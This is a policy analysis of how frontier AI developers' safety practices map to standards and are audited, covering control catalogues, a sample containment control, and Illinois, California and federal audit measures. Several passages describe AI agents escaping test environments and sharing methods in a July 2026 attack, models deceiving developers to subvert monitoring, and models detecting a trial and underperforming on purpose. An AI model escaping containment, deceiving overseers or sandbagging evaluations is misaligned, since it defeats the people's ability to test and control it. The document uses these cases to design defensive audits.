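The attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's incident rules. Most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the July attack, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on how one reads that exception.

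Bonta does not appear to have published guidance on how specific a reference to standards must be. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update some of the act's definitions, taking into account widely accepted standards. Those definitions determine which models and companies the act applies to, not what companies must disclose about standards.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on 1 September. Mills' outlet is a minor trade site, so the number deserves some caution. If the report is right, the Commission can ask developers for the detail their public summaries omit, although the public may never see the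 answers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, an overview of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The act's final version follows California's model of a published safety framework, so developers will probably describe their use of standards to New York in much the same way. Unless New York's officials ask for more, a sentence like OpenAI's may be enough in both states. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028.

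## Control catalogues written for AI and the categories still missing

A developer that wants to cite something more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF can use a control catalogue, which lists individual controls and usually explains how to operate and check each one. Security teams have long had NIST's SP 800-53, which contains about 1,000 controls in 20 families. In a paper posted in October 2023 and again in August 2024, Ee and colleagues pointed out that AI had no equivalent and recommended that NIST or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum write one for frontier developers.

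They based their advice on defence in depth, the principle that safety should never depend on a single layer of protection. Their example is a US bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. In one, three of the four safety mechanisms failed, and only the last prevented a detonation. A catalogue lets a developer count the separate measures that guard against a given harm from a model.

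Ee and colleagues also separated attacks on a model, such as tampering with its training, from attacks people carry out with a model's help. This distinction left out harm a model causes on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Four catalogues

Three organisations have since published catalogues for AI, and NIST has started on one.

The largest of these catalogues is the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance released in July 2025 with 243 controls. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, 2026). *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), by Bregkou, an analyst at the Alliance, lists 247 control objectives in 18 domains. One domain, Model Security, has 13 controls and no counterpart in the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services.

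AIUC-1 is a certifiable standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed start-up. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says it has more than 50 controls in six domains and describes its ambition as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* recommends it for companies whose agents deal with customers, read confidential data or handle critical work.

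In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) merged more than 100 draft controls into 42 and linked these to 50 risk scenarios. They work for Credo AI, which develops AI governance software, and wrote the framework for enterprises.

NIST is working on overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, someone writing an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance and fill in values the catalogue leaves open. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, one of them for AI developers. The project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

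| Catalogue | Size | Intended user | Link to ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF | Model developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | 247 control objectives | Cloud, model and application providers, and their customers | Full mapping to both, with gaps marked | Separate guidance for them |
| AIUC-1 | More than 50 controls | Companies that build or deploy AI agents | Mapped to both | No controls for them as suppliers |
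| Unified Control Framework | 42 controls | Enterprises that develop or use AI | Risk list drawn partly from the AI RMF; no full published mapping to either | One control on frontier safety |
| NIST overlays | 59 controls and enhancements in the January 2026 outline | Organisations that already run a security programme | For use alongside the AI RMF; no mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 in the outline | A later volume |

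### What the catalogues offer a model developer

The AI Controls Matrix is the only finished catalogue of the four with its own guidance for companies that train models. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* extend a company's audit policies to model development. A developer can assess itself against the matrix or have a third party certify it, through a scheme called STAR for AI. An auditor could therefore fail a developer on a control that is specific enough.

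Bregkou lists model weight protection under the Model Security domain, so the matrix covers this practice more directly than ISO/IEC 42001. The domain also covers poisoned or manipulated models, unauthorised access, the security of running models, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. These controls all protect the model from attack, so a developer could meet every one and still release a model that helps someone shut down a hospital.

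According to CompliancePoint, AIUC-1 requires a company to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. But Trout and colleagues note that the standard has no controls for upstream model providers. A firm that builds a customer service agent on another company's model can presumably document the guardrails that came with the model, and nobody using AIUC-1 would then examine the company that trained it.

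The Unified Control Framework uses a single entry, CONTROL-021, to cover most of what a frontier safety framework contains. It calls for policies on scaling up AI systems, with risk assessments, capability thresholds and limits on deployment. Fairness testing and monitoring, by comparison, take up two entries. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes summarised large undertakings in one control so that companies could build on existing processes. That makes sense for a retailer with a chatbot, but an auditor who checks only whether a frontier developer has such a policy will learn very little.

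CONTROL-037 calls for testing systems for goal drift and deceptive behavior, and for using interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings. Few general frameworks mention either practice. But Eisenberg et al. have not measured how much any of their controls reduces risk, and their reviewers were mostly colleagues.

They added the last control after comparing their first 41 with Colorado's original AI Act and finding that they had procedures for harmful content and for privacy breaches but none for incidents in general. A similar comparison with a developer's safety policy might reveal other omissions.

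NIST's developer volume could eventually be the most useful of all. It is supposed to connect SP 800-53 to guidance on secure development and to NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft about harm people might do with a model. But the volume doesn't exist yet. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June, and in late October that outline was still the newest draft on the project page. The outline deals with predictive AI, with forecasting machine failures and screening job applicants as examples.

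The outline also assumes that the AI systems are "moderate" impact. Federal rules reserve "high" for systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects, and a frontier developer's weights seem to fit that description. NIST says it will revisit the assumption.

### Reading the gap counts

Bregkou reports how far other documents cover the AI Controls Matrix:

| Document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
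|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AI RMF and its Generative AI Profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |
| AIUC-1 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |

Every row adds up to 247, so the percentages are shares of the matrix, not of the other documents.

The contrast between the first two rows is also hard to believe. Bregkou attributes the AI RMF's 110 full gaps to its leaving matters such as data centre security and key management to other documents. But ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most security measures to ISO/IEC 27001 and has only five full gaps. The mappers may have counted its broad clauses on treating risk as coverage of specific technical controls, which would make that coverage only nominal.

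The figures for AIUC-1 are easier to interpret because 97 of its 104 full gaps are subjects that it leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 by design.

### Seven candidate categories

Seven practices of frontier developers still lack a control that fits them well. For each practice, the table lists the nearest existing control and the catalogue that comes closest to supplying a suitable one.

| Candidate category | Nearest existing control | What it lacks | Closest catalogue |
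|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds with a response fixed in advance | ISO/IEC 42001 clause 6.1.2; AI RMF Map 1.5 | A response that the developer cannot change after seeing the result | Unified Control Framework (CONTROL-021), in name |
| Adequacy of capability tests | ISO/IEC 42001 control A.6.2.4; AI RMF Measure 2.13 | A minimum effort to draw out what the model can do | Unified Control Framework (CONTROL-022), in part |
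| Sufficiency of safeguards | AI RMF Measure 2.6 | A defined attack that the safeguards must withstand | AIUC-1, for deployed agents |
| Containment in training and testing | SP 800-53 on process isolation (SC-39) and preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) | A trial against the model that will run inside | None |
| Approval of internal use | ISO/IEC 42001 control A.6.2.5 | A rule that use by staff counts as deployment | None |
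| Authority to halt | SP 800-53 on fail-safe procedures (SI-17); AI RMF Manage 2.4 | A named person, a deadline, and stopping as the default | Unified Control Framework (CONTROL-030), in name |
| Access for outside evaluators | AI Controls Matrix A&A-02 | Access to the model itself | AI Controls Matrix, for yearly audits only |

A company could follow CONTROL-021 and choose its threshold after seeing the test results. Signatories of the EU Code write their own risk tiers, but they have less freedom because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must apply defined tiers with safety margins before they proceed.

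For **capability tests**, CONTROL-022 directs testers to look for ways to misuse a system, including by several people working together. AIUC-1 instead bases certification on reaching set scores in quarterly tests, according to Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for the company behind the standard. A pass mark works for reliability because a company wants its agent to score well and will try hard. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is convenient for the company, so it benefits from trying less. A control for these tests would have to specify how much effort goes into testing as well as the score.

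AIUC-1's scores are more directly useful for safeguards, because a customer learns much more from how many attacks get through than from confirmation that a filter exists. For severe harms, a control would also need to specify how skilled the attackers are and how long they get, since a specialist with a month may get past a safeguard that stops an amateur for an hour.

Existing controls may not cover **internal use** if a company defines "deployment" as release to customers. Its staff can then use a new model as a coding agent for months before any deployment control applies. California's SB 53 does not close this gap, because it lets developers decide whether anyone must approve internal use.

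The nearest controls on **halting** were written for other problems. Under SI-17, an organisation lists possible failures and a procedure for each, so a developer that never listed "model leaves its test environment" would have no procedure to follow. CONTROL-030 includes the ability to override a system, but it covers people's interactions with an AI product and doesn't specify who may stop a training run that has cost millions of dollars.

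For **outside evaluators**, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* include a control that requires independent assessments at least once a year. An auditor could satisfy it by reading policies and logs without using the model. A year is also a long interval for a frontier developer. OpenAI, for example, introduced GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

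### A sample control for containment

Containment is a good category to work out in full because SP 800-53 already has many relevant controls. NIST's January outline also extends least privilege to models. However, no catalogue includes a test of whether the model can get around the limits on its access. The control, evidence and test below are illustrative and do not come from any published standard.

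> **Illustrative control.** Before agents use tools in training or testing, staff who did not build the environment instruct the agents' model to reach a marked server outside it. The server sits behind a second barrier, so a successful attempt does not reach the internet. Staff make at least three attempts for each agent in the planned run. If any attempt succeeds, the run does not start until staff close the route and repeat the whole trial. They also repeat it after any change to the environment's network, credentials or shared services.

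The developer would keep this illustrative evidence:

- the plan for the run, with the model version and the number of agents
- the marked server's log, on a system that the agents cannot alter
- a record of each route found and how staff closed it
- the name of the person who allowed the run to start, and the time

To test this control, an auditor could, for example, pick ten runs from the billing records for computing time, so that the developer can't leave out an awkward one. For each run, the auditor checks that the trial ended before the run began and that staff made enough attempts. Suppose one run used 400 agents, for which the control required 1,200 attempts. If the log shows only 1,000, the developer fails. It would also fail if it had replaced a shared credential and restarted without a new trial. In July, OpenAI rebuilt a compromised internal service and resumed its cyber evaluations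 two days later. This control would have required another trial before they resumed.

As with capability tests, a clean result from a small trial proves little. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate 300 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A run with 1,200 agents, roughly the number in July, would then produce about 12 escapes. If the trial instead made three attempts for each of the 1,200 agents, and all 3,600 failed, the true rate would be unlikely to exceed 1 in 1,200, or about one expected escape per run. The second barrier is needed because even one escape is too many.

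This calculation treats the attempts as independent. In July the agents shared what they had learned, so a trial of agents working alone would understate the danger. A model might also detect the trial and deliberately underperform. Three attempts per agent is a rough figure that specialists would want to revise. Even with these limitations, a developer could not meet this control merely by judging its own isolation to be good enough.

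### Overlays or new controls

Many practitioners would rather build on existing frameworks than add controls of their own for frontier models. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that governance of AI agents should be a layer on top of what organisations already have, and praises AIUC-1 because each of its requirements maps to an existing standard. Companies already complain about the number of frameworks they have to follow. A security team that knows SP 800-53 could apply an overlay much sooner than learn a new catalogue.

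Another argument for overlays is technical. Many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks that each organisation fills in, such as how often to run a check. If an overlay fills in a blank, the developer no longer sets that part of the target. Overlays may also be easier to keep current. Trout and colleagues point out that standard-setters must either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or keep them abstract and give little guidance. A new version of AIUC-1 comes out every quarter, far more often than ISO revises its standards.

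The case for separate controls starts with risk tolerance, which NIST's AI RMF leaves to each organisation. A profile that does the same has the same problem. Overlays are also optional, and NIST tells organisations that they can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. In the January outline, NIST proposed setting values in only one of eleven example controls, the one on vulnerability scanning, and did not propose changing the requirement itself in any of them. The outline is an early draft about ordinary business uses, so the volume for developers may well be stricter.

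The developer usually sets the target, as critics say, and writing a new control does not by itself change that. A company that adopts CONTROL-021, which is new, still picks its own thresholds. An overlay with fixed values would do more if someone made it binding. An overlay could work for containment because the basic controls exist and mainly lack a demanding test. It could also work for the authority to halt, by adding the missing failure to the list and setting a deadline.

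Approval of internal use, access for outside evaluators and responses fixed in advance need controls of their own. The nearest existing controls deal with customer releases, yearly audits and general risk criteria, and filling in their blanks would not make them cover these practices. NIST has left room for new controls by asking reviewers whether its overlays should include ones that SP 800-53 lacks. Anyone drafting them could borrow wording from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is in the public domain, though METR does not consider it state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

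With either approach, it is harder to settle whether tests are adequate and safeguards are sufficient. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose four questions for deciding whether software can enforce a rule while an agent is running: can it observe the event, is the rule clear enough to apply, can it step in early enough, and can someone later prove what happened? Their proposal draws on 24 sources and one worked business example, with no new experiments, but the second question is useful here. It is clear whether a marked server has received a connection, but two competent biologists can disagree about whether a test drew out everything a model knows. For these two categories, a control can set a minimum effort and require someone independent to judge the result, but it can't replace that judgement.

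The AI Controls Matrix seems the most practical place to add such controls now, since it already has guidance for model developers and a route to certification. The Cloud Security Alliance would have to choose figures such as the three attempts per agent and revise them as models improve.

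## How mappings and the practices behind them are audited

A control protects people only if staff carry it out and it works. An auditor who receives a mapping between a developer's safety practices and a standard can therefore ask three separate questions:

- *Is the mapping correct?* The auditor compares the two texts and decides whether the practice matches the standard in the way the mapping claims.
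- *Does the control exist and operate?* The auditor looks for evidence that staff carried it out when they should have.
- *Does the control reduce the risk?* Someone has to test whether the harm has become less likely or less severe.

A developer can accurately map a rule to a framework even if its staff ignore the rule. Most audits examine whether controls operate, but they provide much less information about the risk, which is presumably what most outsiders care about. For example, staff can run a filter exactly as required even though a skilled attacker can bypass it in an hour.

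### What each kind of audit can establish

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. ISO published it in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate.

A first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, check the scope and the Statement of Applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company's practices match its documents. The company must correct any major failure before it receives a certificate. Yearly surveillance audits cover only part of the system, and the auditors examine the whole system again before the certificate expires.

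These audits mostly establish whether controls operate. They also cover some mapping, because auditors check that the company compared its controls with Annex A and justified what it left out. But they don't normally check crosswalks the company publishes on its website, such as one between its safety policy and the AI RMF. They rely largely on the company's own risk criteria and measurements.

In an attestation, an accountant evaluates a subject against a set of criteria. The American accountants' attestation standards require the criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and available to the report's readers. SOC 2 comes with its own criteria, but a company can hire an accountant to examine something else against different ones. An accountant could in principle examine a mapping, using NIST's definitions of "equal" and "subset of" as criteria. The accountant would first need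 to believe that two qualified people would choose the same labels, and the few studies of agreement between mappings only modestly support this.

Accountants also can't assess the question about risk without measurable criteria. They can check whether a named executive approved the release before customers had access, but not OpenAI's conclusion that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra sufficiently reduced the risk, unless someone defines "sufficiently".

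Accountants also offer different levels of assurance. In an examination, they gather enough evidence to give an opinion with reasonable assurance. In a review, they do less work and report only whether they noticed anything that looked wrong. Under agreed-upon procedures, they carry out specified tests and report each result without giving an opinion. This last option could suit a developer that makes few release decisions, because readers would see what the accountant found for each decision.

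| Kind of audit | Is the mapping correct? | Does the control operate? | Does it reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO certification | Only for the comparison with Annex A | Yes, by sampling, within the certificate's scope | Mostly on the company's own measurements |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Not normally | Yes, over a period, for the described system | No |
| Other attestation | Yes, if the mapping is the subject and the criteria are clear enough | Yes | Only where someone has set a measurable target |
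| Internal audit | Yes, if the board puts it in the plan | Yes, with the deepest access | In part, with help from specialists |
| Technical evaluation by outsiders | No | Only for technical safeguards | Yes, for the model version and conditions tested |

Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute test models directly, so they come closest to measuring risk. Their tests don't show whether the developer's staff follow procedures, and a new model or attack can make the results obsolete.

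### One row from claim to finding

Suppose a developer has a rule that a named executive must read the final safety test results and sign an approval before anyone outside the test team uses a new model. It publishes a mapping in which this rule is a "superset of" the deployment control in ISO/IEC 42001 (A.6.2.5). An auditor could examine the row as follows:

| Step | Is the mapping correct? | Does the control operate? |
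|---|---|---|
| Claim | The rule contains everything in the deployment control | The executive signed before each model went into use |
| Criterion | The text of A.6.2.5: a documented deployment plan, and requirements met before release | The developer's own rule |
| Evidence | Both texts and the mapper's written reason | Server logs, signed approvals and test reports, all with times |
| Test | Look in the rule for each duty in the control | For each of the year's six models, compare the time of the signature with the time of first use |
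| Finding | The rule doesn't require a deployment plan, so the correct label is "intersects with" | Five models pass; staff used the sixth for two days before the executive signed |

A useful finding also gives the cause and the possible consequence. If the cause is that an engineer could switch on access without the approval, the developer should make the system block access until the executive has signed, because reminding staff of the rule would still leave engineers able to bypass it.

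The auditor still wouldn't know whether the approvals made anyone safer. An evaluator could test this by trying to get the five properly approved models to give the harmful help that, according to the test reports, they refuse to give. If the evaluator succeeded within an afternoon, the approvals would have done little for safety, even though the control operated in five of six cases.

### Why a sample is not enough for release decisions

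Auditors rarely check every item. A company might approve 4,000 software changes a year, of which the auditor tests 25. If 5% of the changes broke the approval rule, the chance that the sample contains none of them is:

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

So the auditor would miss the problem about 28% of the time. A sample of 59 would reduce that chance to about 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

For ordinary software changes, a company can reasonably live with this. Most unapproved changes do no harm, and next year's auditor gets another chance to find the pattern. A frontier developer makes only a handful of major releases a year, and a single bad one could cause severe harm. If one of six releases skipped the approval, the chance of missing it depends on how many the auditor picks at random:

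- Three of the six: 1 − 3/6 = 50%
- Five of the six: 1 − 5/6 ≈ 17%
- All six: 0%

A compliance rate also means little for such a small group. Five correct approvals out of six is 83%, but the sixth model could be the one that had crossed a capability threshold. The auditor therefore needs to examine every decision, and should build the list from access logs or computing bills instead of asking the release team for it, because the team's list could omit a model that only staff used. The list should also include decisions to widen access, since a developer may release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

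Auditors can still reasonably sample access requests and routine alerts, and software can often check all of them. But some items matter far more than others, as OpenAI's mishandled alert of 27 June showed.

### An internal audit function for frontier developers

Someone inside the company could examine each release decision soon after managers make it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent team for this kind of work. They point out that outside evaluators test particular models and that ISO and SOC 2 audits cover security, but they found little evidence that anyone independently checks a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework.

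ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, but their results go to the relevant managers. The internal audit team that Gomez and colleagues describe instead reports directly to the board, as internal auditors in banks and listed companies usually do. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, but it does not specify who does the checking.

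The plan could include audits at three levels:

- *Model*: whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model really does, and whether safeguards hold up under attack.
- *System*: whether access controls protect the weights, monitoring produces useful alerts and response teams can act on them.
- *Governance*: whether the right people made a decision with the right information, and whether the company kept its own commitments.

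Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and last longer, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures but left known flaws unpatched. Combining the levels of audit makes such failures less likely to be missed, but costs more in total.

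They favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could then stay with employees, but this would limit what the specialists could check. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, for example, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

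Timing is harder to solve. Gomez and colleagues say yearly audits suit governance and stable systems, while serious incidents or newly crossed thresholds may justify quarterly ones. But they put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit's findings could be three models old before the next audit. The unscheduled reviews they describe take six to eight weeks, so even one that began on release day would end after customers had used the model for more than a month. Auditors would have to start during testing to influence a release.

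The internal audit proposal draws on professional standards and experience elsewhere, and the paper doesn't report a trial at any developer. Its ratings of cost and disruption are the writers' judgement. Reporting directly to the board helps only if the board wants to hear bad news and can overrule the chief executive. Because the findings normally stay inside the company, internal audit can improve decisions without giving outsiders much reason to trust them.

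### Proposed levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is intended for outsiders, proposes audits that would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, such as training processes, records of decisions and staff interviews. Unlike ordinary certification, this design could address all three questions about a mapping.

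The auditors would look at the whole company, including its internal use of models. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about an organisation from a test of one component. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment, later illustrated their point.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions:

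- *AAL-1* is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly report on particular systems. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- *AAL-2* requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at company-wide risks. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
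- *AAL-3* and *AAL-4* would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

A company audited at a higher level isn't necessarily safer, since an AAL-2 audit could find worse practices than an AAL-1 audit. Developers might advertise the level as a safety grade, so a report should always present it alongside the findings.

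Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. That would fit release cycles much better than a three-year certificate. Some of the paper's dozens of contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business from its recommendations.

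In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring covered developers to engage an independent evaluator who receives their unredacted risk reports, uses their most capable models and questions their staff (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's overall assessment of each risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including criticism of the developer's conduct.

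This directly assesses whether the developer has reduced the risk. It is also stricter than Anthropic's arrangement with METR for Claude Opus 5.5 three months later, which let Anthropic edit METR's summary.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law, SB 315, largely follows California's SB 53 in requiring a published safety framework, but adds a yearly audit from January 2028. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a broader shift from making companies document how they manage AI risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

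The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff and given them real authority.

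The audit criteria come from the section itself, which lists the subjects a framework must describe, and from the developer's published framework, which the section requires the developer to follow. The second set of criteria therefore depends on the developer's wording. An auditor can check every signature if the framework promises that no model will be released before a named officer has signed, but has little to measure if it promises only to keep risk at "acceptable levels", as OpenAI's current framework does.

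The audit covers mappings because one of the listed subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. An auditor could ask OpenAI what it took from ISO/IEC 42001 and would be entitled to any material reasonably necessary for the answer. As under SB 53, though, a vague answer might be enough.

DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls". Auditors will need a standard to judge them by, and will probably take it from frameworks they already use, such as COBIT or the SOC 2 criteria. COBIT would suit checking whether senior staff have real authority, but audits of capability tests would have the same weaknesses as the criteria they borrowed.

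Generally accepted auditing standards also allow sampling, and the bill doesn't require the auditor to examine every release. The auditor could miss a skipped approval, or find it and judge it immaterial.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the engrossed version gives it 30 days to do so. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for them to see the full report. The developer decides what to redact, on grounds the law allows, and must describe and justify the redactions where it can. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones.

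### California registers the auditors

California did the opposite and regulated auditors before requiring audits. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), signed in September 2026, sets up a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law must first be registered. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires developers to hire an auditor.

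Registered auditors must disclose which standards they apply, and the law lists those of ISO, NIST and professional accountancy bodies as examples. They must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Auditors may have very few such standards to follow when they assess a capability evaluation or a containment trial.

The rules on audit reports are more useful. An auditor must say whether the company followed its own safety protocols. The auditor must also list anything within the scope that was not assessed and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by covering the required subjects and following their professional standards.

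A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme in which "independent verification organisations" would assess AI systems and models. The organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

The final bill is much weaker than its early versions. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that early versions would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, and that a later one would have had a state commission write standards for auditors. In the final version, a state agency convenes working groups to help identify standards and must act on choosing the organisations by January 2028. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, calls the two laws a first step towards audit requirements.

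Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper reports that a draft bill would have the US federal government issue licences to verification organisations for large frontier developers to hire, and that a Virginia law requires a study of the idea.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, so the accord leaves out at least one company with a published frontier safety framework.

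Each signatory promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar structure, but in theirs the internal auditors work for the board from the start.

The external auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems operate as intended. The company largely sets the criteria, since it decides how these systems are intended to operate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies plan to develop standards together.

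The accord has since acquired some dates. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports these milestones:

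- By 31 December 2026, the companies form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they have minimum standards for internal controls in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. It would be better for the auditor to help draft measurable standards, although the same firm shouldn't then certify its own work.

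Two of the signatories had already gone further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An evaluator inside the company could follow a release decision as it is made, read unfavourable as well as favourable results, and object before customers get the model. The evaluator would still need criteria, and Anthropic's June proposal would be a good starting point because it specifies what the evaluator may see, judge and publish.

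The December milestones that CNA lists don't mention embedded evaluators.

### Competence, independence and access

It is fair to ask who is competent to do these audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, Illinois left roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Much of the work is already familiar. Gomez and colleagues judge that ordinary IT audit skills transfer well to access controls, logs and incident response, and that governance audits need even less specialised knowledge. There will also be few audits, because only about a dozen companies have published a frontier safety framework. Illinois lets an audit firm hire or contract specialists, and California requires the team as a whole to have the right skills.

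This reply is convincing on whether controls operate but weaker on risk. An auditor who can check that an executive signed a test report may be unable to tell whether the test was any good. Developers also want to hire the few people who can judge the test, and they can probably pay them more than audit firms can.

That makes auditors' independence harder to secure. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. California bars auditors from examining their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Neither state's rules stop a developer from choosing its auditor and replacing one that proves too strict. A small firm that earns 40% of its income from one developer has a strong reason to be lenient even when its fee is fixed.

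California also softened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred them for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction, standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and research into other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US listed companies. Limits on replacing an auditor seem the easiest of these ideas to add to the Illinois law.

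Developers reasonably object to broad access, because each additional person who can reach model weights or attack methods increases the risk of theft. Illinois gives auditors access to whatever is reasonably necessary, but lets developers require that the review take place on their premises and restrict notes and copies. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest showing the most sensitive material on site, to only part of the audit team.

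Such limits protect secrets, but they can weaken the audit record. California requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, which is difficult if a developer does not let evidence leave its premises. The developer could store a sealed copy of the evidence for a later reviewer. Illinois could also adopt California's rule that auditors disclose gaps in their access. The engrossed bill requires a report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, but readers also need to know what the auditor asked for and did not get.
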